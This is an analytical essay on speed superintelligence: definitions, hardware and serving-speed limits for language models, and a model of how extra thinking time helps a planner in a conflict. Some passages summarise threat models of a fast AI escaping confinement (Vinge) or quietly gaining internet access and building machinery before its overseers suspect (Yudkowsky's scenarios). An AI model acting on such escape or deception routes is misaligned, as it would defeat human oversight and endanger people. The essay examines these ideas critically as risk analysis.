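# Speed superintelligence and the strategic value of extra thinking time

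## What is a speed superintelligence, and how much time would it have?

A speed superintelligence is a mind that can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. By "much faster" he meant several orders of magnitude, or hundreds, thousands or even millions of times as fast as a person. Such a mind need not have any insight that a clever human lacks, because its advantage is extra time to think. Between a threat on Monday and a reply due on Tuesday, it could do as much thinking as a person does in years. How much that would help in a conflict is an open question. The extra thinking might produce deeper plans, many run-throughs of the conflict and a prepared answer to most of what the other side could do, or it might add little after the first few weeks' worth.

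Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to reproduce its thinking. He wrote that an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic holds up, since five hours at that speed contain 50,000 hours of thought, or nearly six years without a break. He also wrote that if a friend dropped a teacup, the emulation would watch it fall for several hours. That is a little too long, because a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would be 75 minutes to a mind running ten thousand times faster than ours.

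Bostrom also described two other forms of superintelligence. A collective superintelligence consists of a great many lesser minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any present-day institution. Companies and scientific fields are weaker forms of collective intelligence. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, by a margin like the one between people and chimpanzees. Bostrom expected a speed superintelligence to excel at long series of steps that must happen in order, and a collective one to excel at work that can be split into parts. He thought quality superintelligence was probably the most capable form, because some problems may be beyond ordinary minds, however many or fast they are. Any of the three could eventually build the other two, so the distinction matters most in a conflict too short for that.

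### Earlier versions of the idea

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had already described the fast mind in *Technological Singularity* (1993), calling it "weak superhumanity". He was arguing against the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. If you were locked in your house with limited data access to the outside, Vinge argued, and your masters thought a million times more slowly than you, you would surely come up with an escape over some years of your own time. Three of those years would be about a minute and a half for your masters.

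Vinge nevertheless did not expect much from speed alone. He guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. He also wrote that a mind whose capacity never grows would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. At a millionfold speedup, a few thousand years take a day or two. Both remarks are guesses, but they are an early form of the worry about saturation, the point after which more thinking adds almost nothing to the result. He expected far more from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is qualitatively better, and doubted that even a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to human insight.

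In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on the dangers of AI, also considered a mind running a million times faster than a human's and described what it might do. In his scenario, it works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from commercial laboratories, and uses them to begin building molecular nanotechnology, machinery that assembles things atom by atom. He put the turnaround at about a week, mostly for laboratory work and couriers. At that speed, a week holds more than 19,000 years of thought. He argued that once the mind had machinery as fast as itself, people would have lost before they could even decide to respond. He offered the details as speculation and said that, with so many years to think, the machine would probably find a better route. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement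 to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses a lower figure of 10,000 times human speed, which it describes as already possible on existing computer hardware.

In stories like these the fast mind is usually also a brilliant one, which makes it hard to see how much of the work speed is doing. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separated the two. An intelligence explosion, an idea that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965, is a process in which machines smarter than people design machines smarter still. A speed explosion needs no increase in smartness. Chalmers traced the argument for it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and to an early essay by Yudkowsky from 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that machines of human ability take over the designing. The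 first doubling takes two years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

On paper, speed becomes infinite after four years, though Chalmers noted that physics would stop the process earlier, and Yudkowsky has since disowned the argument from hardware trends. The distinction between the two explosions is still useful because either could happen without the other. Chalmers assumed throughout that speeding up a mind, with no other relevant change, does not make it more intelligent. By his convention, a mind of ordinary human ability running a million times faster than normal would not be a superintelligence, but by Bostrom's it would. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it means that arguments for the power of a smarter mind can't be applied to one that is merely faster, so the value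 of speed needs a separate argument.

### Subjective time

The speedup factor is how many times faster than a human a mind thinks. Multiplying it by a period of calendar time gives subjective time, the amount of human-equivalent thinking the mind can do in that period. The word "subjective" here doesn't imply that the mind is conscious, or that it isn't.

| Speedup factor | Subjective time per calendar day | Subjective time per hour | Calendar time for one subjective year |
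|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 days | 4 days | 3.7 days |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 6 weeks | 8.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 27 years | 1.1 years | 53 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | about 2,700 years | 114 years | 32 seconds |

If anything, these figures understate the gap between a fast mind and a human planner, because a machine does not sleep. At a factor of 1,000, a calendar day contains 24,000 hours of thought, and a person who works 2,000 hours a year would need twelve years to work that many hours. At the same speed, half an hour's warning of a missile attack would give the machine three weeks to think, and the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would give it about 36 years.

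The table counts only thinking time. Events still happen at their normal pace, so a planner thinking 1,000 times faster than a person who receives one intelligence report each morning waits 2.7 subjective years between reports. A single speedup factor is also a simplification, since a machine may be a million times faster than a person at arithmetic and only a few times faster at something else. Current AI models already write faster than people, but turning that into a speedup factor takes some care.

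### How to count machine thought

Nobody has run a human mind at a thousand times its normal speed, so much of the measurable evidence about extra machine thinking comes from language models. These are programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue a text one piece, or token, at a time. A thousand tokens make roughly 750 English words. Developers use a large amount of computing to train a model, then a further amount each time it answers a question. This second amount is called inference compute, or test-time compute, and researchers usually count it in tokens. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of working before it answers uses far more inference compute than one that answers straight away.

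A token count doesn't show whether the thinking was serial or parallel. In serial thinking, a model writes one long chain of reasoning, computing each new token from the ones before it, so later steps can use the results of earlier ones. In parallel thinking, it makes many separate attempts side by side, and a person or program then picks the best attempt or the most common answer. For example, 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, could be one chain or a hundred parallel attempts of 1,000 tokens each. The single chain takes about a hundred times as long, but its last token can depend on 99,999 earlier ones rather than at most 999.

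A speedup shortens that wait. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching together find it only a bit sooner than one of them would, depending on how much they vary and whether they can divide up the search. A mind running a hundred times faster can also do the work of a hundred people by making their attempts one after another, but the hundred people can't reproduce a chain of thought a hundred times longer than any of them can finish. The guide concludes that a speed superintelligence should do at least as well as a comparable collective one. The one exception it gives is that groups combine people with different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind might also vary its approach over time.

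Yudkowsky made the same distinction in 2013 in *New report*, the announcement of a long paper on the returns to intelligence, and called what speed provides "serial causal depth". One of his examples was the chess match that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, won against a large crowd of people who voted on their moves over the internet. Kasparov was also a much better player than most of the voters, so the match is some evidence that many people's abilities combine poorly, but it isn't evidence about speed. The same caution applies to language models. A gain from a thousand parallel attempts comes from the number of attempts, and it may be larger or smaller than the gain from one chain a thousand times as long.

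### Thinking longer and acting sooner

A side with a speed advantage can choose how to use it. Suppose an opponent issues an ultimatum that expires in 24 hours, and a human planner would need ten full days of thought to work out a good reply. A mind that thinks 1,000 times faster would have that reply in under 15 minutes. It could act immediately, before the opponent expects a response. It could keep thinking until the deadline and put 1,000 days of thought into the reply instead of ten. Or it could stop after an hour, having done six weeks of thinking with 23 hours left before the deadline.

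The case for acting at once owes most to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel whose briefings did much to shape American military thinking after Vietnam. Boyd described each side in a conflict as repeatedly observing what is happening, orienting (making sense of it in light of experience and habit), deciding, and acting. He was talking about operating inside an opponent's "OODA loop" by the mid-1970s, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, although he did not sketch the loop itself until the early 1990s. In one of his charts, which *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010) reproduces, he advises a side to "operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries", where tempo is how quickly a side observes, decides and acts compared with its opponent. When the faster side acts, it changes the situation, so the slower side finishes a decision about circumstances that no longer hold. The slower side has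 to start observing again, and the situation changes again before it has finished. The U.S. Marine Corps teaches that with each cycle the slower side's actions fit the true situation less well, and that even a small edge in speed can be decisive if a commander exploits it repeatedly. Brian Price (2023), however, argues in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* that Boyd's aim was to confuse and isolate an opponent, with speed as one means among several, and points to insurgents who keep the initiative at a slow tempo and outlast the other side.

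Human commanders have to choose between thinking longer and acting sooner. The Marine Corps manual *Command and Control* (1996) treats this tension as the fundamental challenge of command. A commander can nearly always reduce uncertainty by learning more about the situation, but gathering and digesting information takes time, during which existing knowledge goes out of date and the enemy may be acting. A large speedup removes most of the delay from digesting information. At a factor of 1,000, a mind that delays its move by one minute gets almost 17 hours of thought. The speedup doesn't make gathering information any faster, since scouts and satellites report no sooner than before.

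Speed can be used to think for longer or to act earlier, and the two uses need different evidence. Measuring the value of longer thought requires cases in which the deadline stays fixed and only the amount of thinking varies, such as chess players given more minutes on the clock, experts given longer to decide, or language models given a larger token budget. These cases show how decision quality changes with thinking time, including whether and where it levels off. Measuring the value of earlier action requires cases in which the decision stays much the same and only its timing changes. Traders racing one another to the same price come close to this.

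Success at acting faster than a rival is weak evidence of success at using extra thinking time, and vice versa. A trader who has spotted a mispriced share has almost nothing left to think about, and may take the whole profit by placing an order a few millionths of a second before a rival. Negotiators who must submit a final text on a fixed date gain nothing by finishing early, but might gain a good deal from another year's work on the wording. An opponent who catches up removes the advantage in tempo but not the extra thinking time. If both sides reach a speedup of 1,000, each still has 2.7 years of thinking time per day to improve its plans.

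## How fast could a machine mind run, and how fast do today's models think?

People who expect machine minds to run thousands or millions of times faster than brains usually reason from a comparison of brain cells with computer chips. Bostrom made this comparison in a passage of *Superintelligence* that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second (2 gigahertz), ten million times faster. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while chips can exchange signals optically at the speed of light, 300 million metres a second. Because neurons are so slow, a brain can't perform much more than a hundred sequential steps a second, and it relies on doing an enormous number of things at once. Slow signals also limit its size. For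 any two parts of a brain to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds, the brain must be smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic system with the same delay could be as large as a dwarf planet.

Converting these ratios into a speedup factor requires deciding how many chip operations replace one firing of a neuron. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, allow a thousand. A chip that switches a billion times a second is ten million times faster than a neuron that fires a hundred times a second, and dividing by a thousand gives their speedup factor of 10,000.

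### The objection to clock speeds

The online post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* rejects this whole way of counting, because no useful piece of work fits into one clock cycle. Its example is the A100, a graphics processor (GPU) that Nvidia sells for AI work. Fetching data from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 cycles. A matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, which is more than 6,000 cycles, and one that makes good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds. A large model passes every token through roughly 100 layers, with at least two multiplications per layer, one after another:

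200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second

That is not far from human reading speed. The post also compares raw computing power. A common estimate puts the brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the same as one H100, the A100's successor. If a brain could use all of that power to run a language model of the time, it would produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. The post concludes that the models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

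One reader commented that 50 tokens a second is already very fast by human standards, since it comes to about five lines of code a second, or 18,000 an hour, easily a hundred times what an average programmer writes. The reader conceded that models at the time wrote mostly routine code, so much of the output hardly counted as thinking. That concession now looks dated, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record from an organisation that tests AI systems, has carried a warning since May 2026 that its software tasks are too short to measure the best systems reliably beyond work that takes a human expert 16 hours. The post's author replied that a lead in writing speed is still tiny compared with the advantage claimed from computer clock speeds. The author estimated that a model writes perhaps 20 times as fast as a person types, while a computer multiplies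 numbers at least ten billion times as fast as a person does.

The objection is sound against anyone who infers a speedup factor directly from a clock rate. A closer comparison is between the times each system takes for one sequential step. A brain performs about a hundred steps a second, or one every 10 milliseconds. An efficient matrix multiplication on the A100 is 100 times faster than that, and the fastest possible one is about 2,000 times faster. These ratios are rough, because the two kinds of step may do very different amounts of work, but they are far below ten million.

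A purpose-built machine could come closer to the clock rate. Another commenter, an engineer who works on AI chips, proposed giving every connection in the network its own multiplier, much as every connection in a brain has its own synapse. A whole layer would then take a few clock cycles, and the model could run one to two million times as fast as a brain. The engineer estimated that a model with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times the silicon of one H100. The post's author doubted that this would work, because a single chip big enough for a much larger network would be more than a kilometre across, and the speed of light would limit its clock to about 300 kilohertz. The engineer responded by proposing to spread the network over some 10,000 chips with optical links between them. The engineer also thought nobody would build it soon, because slower machines that share their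 hardware get far more value out of the same silicon and power.

### What speed would cost a brain emulation

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) estimated how the cost of running brain emulations, which he calls ems, rises with their speed. He also explained his reasoning on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Brains are very parallel and their cells are much slower than circuits, so in a slow emulation one circuit can simulate many cells in turn, while a faster emulation spreads the same cells over more circuits. Doubling the speed therefore about doubles the cost, up to perhaps a million times human speed. Beyond that, the cost rises proportionally faster than the speed, and grows without limit as the speed approaches a maximum of perhaps a billion times human speed.

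Where cost rises in proportion to speed, a year of thought costs the same at any speed. A government that could afford to run one emulated strategist for a thousand days could get the same amount of thinking in one day for the same total cost, if it could rent a thousand times as much hardware for that day. Hanson added that brief bursts of extra speed might be cheap if the hardware can absorb the heat, which would be useful in a crisis.

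He did not expect emulations to run near the maximum, and took about 1,000 times human speed as typical. How much speed is useful depends on the system a mind manages. Faster minds also need to be closer together to talk. At 1,000 times human speed, two emulations can hold a natural conversation only if they are within about 15 kilometres of each other. At a million times, the same reasoning gives a limit of 15 metres.

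Hanson's estimate remains untested. Language model providers already sell thinking at different speeds, and the cost per unit of thought starts to rise at much lower speeds than he estimated.

### Why a language model has a top speed

A language model chooses each token by passing all the text so far through its layers, and it can't start on the next token until it has chosen the last one. The speed of one chain of thought therefore depends on how long a single pass takes. Ege Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, worked this out for Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. For a model on a single chip, with a short text to read, his formula is:

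time per token = max( pN/B , 2Nb/C )

N is the number of parameters, the numbers the model learned in training, and p is the number of bytes per parameter. B is how many bytes the chip can read from its memory each second, b is how many users it serves at once, and C is how many arithmetic operations it can do each second. On each pass, the chip reads every parameter and does the arithmetic for every user. It does both at the same time, so the pass takes as long as the slower of the two. Llama 3 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An H100 chip reads 3.3 terabytes a second, so one pass would take at least 42 milliseconds, or at most about 24 tokens a second.

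Splitting the model over many chips shortens the reading, because each chip reads only its own share. But the chips must then combine their partial results about four times in every layer, and this takes longer as their number grows. With n chips, L layers and a delay t for each hop between chips, the time per token becomes roughly:

time per token = 4L × 2(√n − 1) × t + pN/(nB)

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and Erdil assumes a hop takes one microsecond. With those values, the model runs fastest on 26 chips. Communication then takes about 2.6 milliseconds per token and reading takes 1.6, so the model produces 234 tokens a second. Adding more chips of the same kind makes it slower. With 100 chips, reading takes very little time, but communication takes nearly 6 milliseconds and the speed falls to about 160 tokens a second.

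Erdil's rule of thumb is that a model's top speed falls with the square root of its number of parameters, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. The same formula gives 966 tokens a second for a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters and 56 for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, based on outside reports of its design. Doubling memory speed cuts the time per token by only about a fifth.

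Some techniques avoid part of the wait. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping the guesses up to the first one it rejects. The rejection rules ensure that the text has the same statistical distribution as the large model's own. Erdil found that this could halve the time per token. Diffusion models go further by not writing in order. They start with all blanks and fill in some of the words on each pass, so a whole passage may need only ten passes. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) timed one, Google's DiffusionGemma, at 500 tokens a second or more. But ten passes allow far fewer successive steps of reasoning than one pass per word, so such a model may do less serial thinking even when it produces many tokens.

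### Why speed costs more per token

A chip takes the same time to read a model's parameters whether it uses them for one user or a hundred, so providers serve many users in one batch and divide the cost among them. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a set of engineering notes, explains why ordinary services tend to settle at similar speeds. Several generations of AI chips have taken about 15 to 20 milliseconds to read their whole memory once, so a model is cheapest to run at around 64 passes a second, with perhaps 2,000 users in a batch, and running it more slowly saves no money.

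To run a model faster, a provider has to use more chips and smaller batches, so that the chips exchange less data. This raises the hardware cost per token. Erdil notes that if communication between chips took no time, speed could quadruple with every doubling of the cost per token, indefinitely. Communication delays prevent this, and the final gains in speed near the peak are very expensive. According to the lecture slides *Serving Intelligence*, running a service 5 to 10 percent slower makes it more than five times as efficient.

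Retail prices show the same premium, though they also reflect promotions and what customers will pay. In February 2026, Willison reported that Anthropic was offering its model Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.5 times the normal speed for six times the price per token. An hour of thinking on that service therefore cost fifteen times as much as an ordinary hour, compared with 2.5 times under Hanson's proportional rule. OpenAI's premium is smaller. Its *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its leading models of 2026, at up to 2.5 times the usual speed, and its *Fast mode* guide lists the price as double the Standard rate.

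### Speeds in late 2026

OpenAI's fastest announced service for a leading model, Ultrafast, runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) describes this as up to 14 times the Standard speed, so Standard must run at about 54 tokens a second. Only a select group of customers had access at launch. Ultrafast runs on Cerebras chips, each made from an entire silicon wafer. The model's parameters are stored in memory on the chip, so they don't have to be fetched from separate memory for every token.

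Other companies reached similar speeds in the same year. In May, VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. That was 23 times the speed of the median provider, or about 43 tokens a second. In June, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) announced 1,000 tokens a second for another trillion-parameter model on ordinary GPUs, at ten times the speed and three times the price of its normal service. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reported that one session of the model on a rack of Nvidia chips reached 848 tokens a second in November, up from 596 about a month before.

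Smaller models can run much faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a cut-down model for programming, passed 1,200 tokens a second in February. The fastest of these is Llama 3.1 8B, which runs at 17,000 tokens a second on a chip that Taalas, a Canadian start-up, built to run only that model. Willison reported both figures. The Taalas chip is a modest version of the dedicated hardware the engineer had in mind, but the model dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the leading ones.

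A person speaks at about 150 words a minute. At three quarters of a word per token, that is a little over 3 tokens a second, which gives a rough conversion to human terms:

| Model and service | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speech |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | about 54 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | up to about 135 | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 225 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one session | 848 | 250 |
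| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 290 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed | 1,000 | 300 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,200 | 360 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas | 17,000 | 5,100 |

So a leading model on the fastest service produces words about 200 times as fast as a person talks. It generates a 20,000-token chain of reasoning in 27 seconds. The same chain takes about six minutes on Standard service, and a person would need 100 minutes to say it aloud.

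Limits like those Erdil calculated apply to particular chips and methods, and they have risen quickly. The clock-speed post cited a limit of 50 tokens a second to explain why nobody served large models much faster, but several companies now serve them at 15 to 20 times that speed. According to the *Serving Intelligence* slides, established technology could reach 5,000 tokens a second for each user, but 50,000 to 100,000 would require new algorithms and hardware. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an online essay, is more optimistic and argues that, with enough money and optimisation, models could write large programs in milliseconds.

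### Time to finish a task

Timing a person and a machine on the same task, done to the same standard, is a better way to compare their thinking speed than counting words. A person judging whether an ultimatum is a bluff does much of the thinking without words, and a model may write thousands of tokens to check something that a person sees at a glance. A model that writes twice as fast but needs twice as many tokens takes just as long to finish.

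METR has the data to do this for software. It pays skilled professionals to do programming, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can, then sets the same tasks for AI agents, which are models that work on their own using tools such as a code editor. The group's best-known figure, the time horizon, is the length of human work that an agent can replace with a 50 percent chance of success, as a note from METR (2026) explains. It doesn't measure how long the agent takes. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Much of this difference comes from taking fewer actions. Agents often write a program in one go where a person would build it up in stages, and they have less to look up. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary greatly with the provider and the setup.

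"Several times" is well short of the factor of 16 that the word count gives for Standard service. Part of the gap arises because agents also spend time on things other than writing. Joyce Er (2026) reports in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* that Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol at Standard and Ultrafast speeds on GDPval, a set of tasks from professional work. Ultrafast finished the tasks 5.6 times as fast, although it can generate tokens up to 14 times as fast. If it generated tokens 14 times as fast throughout, about 12 percent of the Standard time must have gone on things that faster generation doesn't shorten, such as running programs and opening files. Even infinitely fast generation would then finish the tasks only about nine times as fast as Standard. The figures come from Cerebras, which makes the chips and had no reason to understate the gain.

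Er also reports how long two rival models took to complete Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast took 11 hours and 11 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes with comparable accuracy. Ultrafast was seven times faster on the exam, although it generated eleven times as many tokens per second.

Combining METR's finding with the GDPval test gives a rough speedup factor for late 2026. If "several" means four to nine, and Ultrafast multiplies it by 5.6, a leading model on the fastest service finishes tasks about 20 to 50 times sooner than a person does. It would then do three to seven weeks of human-equivalent work in a calendar day. The estimate assumes that a speedup on office work also applies to software. It may also overstate the speedup, because METR's professionals start each task without knowing the project,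 and someone who already knew it would be quicker.

A model can also finish a task sooner without generating tokens faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task in OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also scored higher, at 72.6 percent against 65.7.

Any such speed factor holds only for tasks the machine can do, and only at a given standard of performance. A commenter on the clock-speed post recalled that the chess programs of 1997, running on an ordinary computer, could produce a legal move almost instantly. To play as well as the best humans, though, they needed orders of magnitude more time than those players.

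## What would a planner do with years of thought per day?

At today's speeds, a machine planner would do a few weeks of human work in a day. The people who make the strongest case for speed usually have in mind a machine that thinks at least 10,000 times faster than a human. They argue that such a machine would have a large advantage in a conflict, even if it were no wiser than a capable person.

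According to *Wouldn't humans triumph over a rogue AI*, an online explainer, the AI researcher Andrew Critch illustrates the speed gap with a video of people in a subway slowed to a hundredth of normal speed. He adds that digital minds may eventually run ten million times faster than ours, so that people would look to them "like stationary objects, like plants or rocks". At that speed, one second would last almost four months. The ten-million figure comes from comparing the raw speeds of transistors and brain cells, which overstates the speed of useful thought. But the video's factor of 100 is only two to five times the speedup over humans that the fastest AI services now achieve on whole tasks.

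Yudkowsky makes a longer version of the case in a short story where people stand for a fast AI and the much slower senders of a message stand for us. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries the message, and after seven weeks people have received one frame of a moving picture. The next frame comes ten years later. People have so long to study each frame that they work out much of the physics of the senders' universe from the first three. They eventually persuade the senders to give them internet access, order supplies from the senders' laboratories and build fast machines there before anyone suspects them. The whole contact lasts three days for the senders and half a billion years for the people.

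Speed isn't the only advantage in the story, because its people have an average IQ of 140 and the senders are rather dim. The speedup also works out to about 60 billion, far above the maximum of perhaps a billion that Hanson estimated for brain emulations. The story is more persuasive about how much a patient mind could learn from very little data. A yes-or-no observation can at best halve the possibilities on average, but twenty ideal ones would single out one possibility in a million, though people rarely use evidence nearly that well.

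### The argument in steps

The case for speed depends on five claims:

1. A machine can think thousands of times faster than a person without thinking any worse.
2. In a conflict, people usually run out of time before they run out of useful thinking, so more thought would have given them a better plan.
3. The planner already has enough information for the extra thought to work on.
4. The planner can carry out the better plan with the people, money and equipment it has, although actions still take physical time.
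5. The other side can't make up the difference with more people, earlier preparation or fast machines of its own.

If all five are true, speed alone gives a large advantage. Someone could accept that machines will think very fast and still doubt that the extra thought would keep improving their plans for long.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* argues that strong superiority on just one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. Its example is the Spanish conquistadors, whose lead in science, technology and planning was small compared with the lead it predicts for AI. The Spanish also brought smallpox and fought beside large numbers of local allies, so their success is weak evidence about planning and no evidence about speed of thought. *Resources for Chapter 6* notes that the book's chapter on a fight between people and a superintelligence is titled "We'd Lose",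 but the opponent there is smarter than people as well as faster.

Detailed studies of what speed would make possible are scarce. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI called for engineering studies of how much sooner AIs, including ones that work a hundred times faster than people, could develop a technology such as nanotech. It could think of only one example of such a study. The argument that speed gives an advantage in conflict also rests mostly on stories and analogies, so this section works through what a fast planner could do with its time.

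### Uses for the extra time

A planner that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person would have 240,000 hours of thought, or 120 working years, before the 24-hour ultimatum described earlier expired.

The planner could start by studying. The online essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* imagines a sealed room in which a year passes for every day outside. It finds surprisingly few uses for the room, because people would age inside and couldn't send out for a missing book. An emulated brain would have neither problem and could earn twelve doctorates, which would take up the best years of a person's life. If a doctorate takes 8,000 hours, the planner could finish one in 48 minutes and all twelve in under ten hours. In a crisis, it would be more sensible to learn only the opponent's language and the history of the dispute. The planner could learn only what somebody had already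 written down. Studying would also be less useful to a language model, which has done much of the reading in training.

The planner could then compare many more plans than people usually do. In a *Television and Radio Interview* (1962), published by the American Presidency Project, President John F. Kennedy said that about fifteen advisers spent five or six days working out a response to the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that they frequently changed their views. They settled on a naval quarantine. He thought they would probably have chosen less prudently if they had been forced to act in the first 24 hours. He was judging his own decision after it had succeeded, but he was well placed to know how the advice had changed. In about 11 minutes, the planner could do as much thinking as fifteen people thinking around the clock for five days.

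A longer search helps most when a good plan combines several things that look unimportant separately. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky compared this to breaking into a computer, where an attacker may chain together several minor flaws to gain full control and looks for another route if one is blocked. A hundred small weaknesses in an opponent's position form 161,700 possible sets of three. A person who spent an hour on each set would need about 80 working years to examine them all, while the planner would need 16 hours.

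The planner could also rehearse the whole day 10,000 times at full length, playing the opponent's side as well as its own. Military planners already practise putting themselves in an opponent's position. In a report for the US Joint Staff, Wright (2025) looks at how analysts can do this for day 30, day 100 or day 1,000 of an effort to deter an adversary, when the adversary's reasoning may have changed. A fast planner could model the opponent with great care, but if the model is wrong about what the opponent wants, all 10,000 rehearsals will share the mistake. The mixed record of real wargames makes this a serious worry.

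Some rehearsals would produce responses worth preparing in advance. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI could take its ten best guesses about an unknown fact and build a device that works whichever guess is true. In a crisis, a planner could similarly look for a first move that leaves good options open under all ten guesses. Kennedy valued the quarantine partly for this reason, since he could start at a low level and step up the pressure if it failed.

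Speed also makes some preparation unnecessary. If the opponent does something unexpected and the planner has an hour to respond, it has 10,000 hours of thinking time to work out a reply from scratch. Preparation matters more when the reply must come within seconds, or when it needs ships or supplies that are already in place.

The remaining time could go on checking. The supplement contrasts software with space probes. Programmers release software that doesn't quite work and fix it later, because it is easy to change. Engineers can't easily repair a probe after launch, so they spend a long time getting it right first. A reply to an ultimatum is more like a probe, because it is hard to correct once sent. The planner could spend 1,000 hours of thinking time looking for ways the other side might misread a one-page note, in six minutes of clock time.

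### How many steps ahead could it plan?

A simple model shows how much further ahead a fast planner could look. Suppose each side has ten possible responses at every step, and the planner spends one hour on each line, meaning each complete sequence of moves. There are ten lines of one step, a hundred of two steps and 100,000 of five. The number of steps it can cover is:

steps = log(speedup × hours available ÷ hours per line) ÷ log(responses per step)

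In the 24-hour crisis, a person can cover log(24) ÷ log(10), or about 1.4 steps. They can examine all ten possible first moves in 10 hours and spend the other 14 starting on the second step. The planner with 240,000 hours can cover 5.4 steps. Each further tenfold speedup adds only one step, because every extra step has ten times as many lines. A step is a move by one side, so 5.4 steps is fewer than three exchanges.

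Nobody plans by giving equal attention to every possibility. If the planner can safely ignore most responses, it sees much further:

| Speedup | 10 responses per step | 3 responses per step | 2 responses per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a person) | 1.4 steps | 2.9 steps | 4.6 steps |
| 100 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 11.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 11.3 | 17.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.4 | 15.5 | 24.5 |

Ignoring responses in this way is called pruning, and it helps both sides. The fast planner still sees 3.9 times as far as the person in every column, but its lead grows from four steps to more than thirteen. Good pruning can also substitute for speed. A person who knows which two responses matter sees 4.6 steps ahead. Someone who considers all ten would have to think 1,600 times faster to see as far.

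Chess programs can prune without losing anything, because once a program finds one reply that ruins a move, it can drop that move without examining the other replies. In the best case, this cuts the effective number of responses from ten to about 3.2, which doubles the number of steps each side can look ahead, to 10.8 for the planner and 2.8 for the person. The method assumes that whatever hurts one side helps the other equally. In a nuclear crisis both sides can lose, so a planner would have to rely more on its own judgement about what to ignore.

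Grouping similar situations can help even more. Recalling an ambassador and then putting bombers on alert may lead to much the same situation as doing the two in the opposite order. If order never mattered, the 100,000 five-step lines would lead to only 2,002 different situations. A planner could also sort everything that might happen into, say, 1,000 kinds of situation. Considering ten responses to each kind would take 10,000 hours per step, however far ahead the step was, so the planner could cover 24 steps in the day. A planner ten times faster could cover 240. With this kind of grouping, the number of steps grows in proportion to speed instead of by one for every tenfold increase. The risk is that two situations in the same group differ in a way that turns out to matter.

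In the model, the opponent's real response is always on the list, which is too optimistic. If the list of ten includes it 90 percent of the time, the chance of including it five times in a row is 59 percent. Kennedy gave an example of a response that a list could easily have missed. He thought the Soviet Union withdrew its IL-28 bombers from Cuba partly because American planes kept photographing the island from 200 feet, and that probably nobody would have guessed how much the flights would bother the other side. A fast planner could instead use the same 240,000 hours to list and consider 490 responses at each of two steps, but it would still have to think of the right one.

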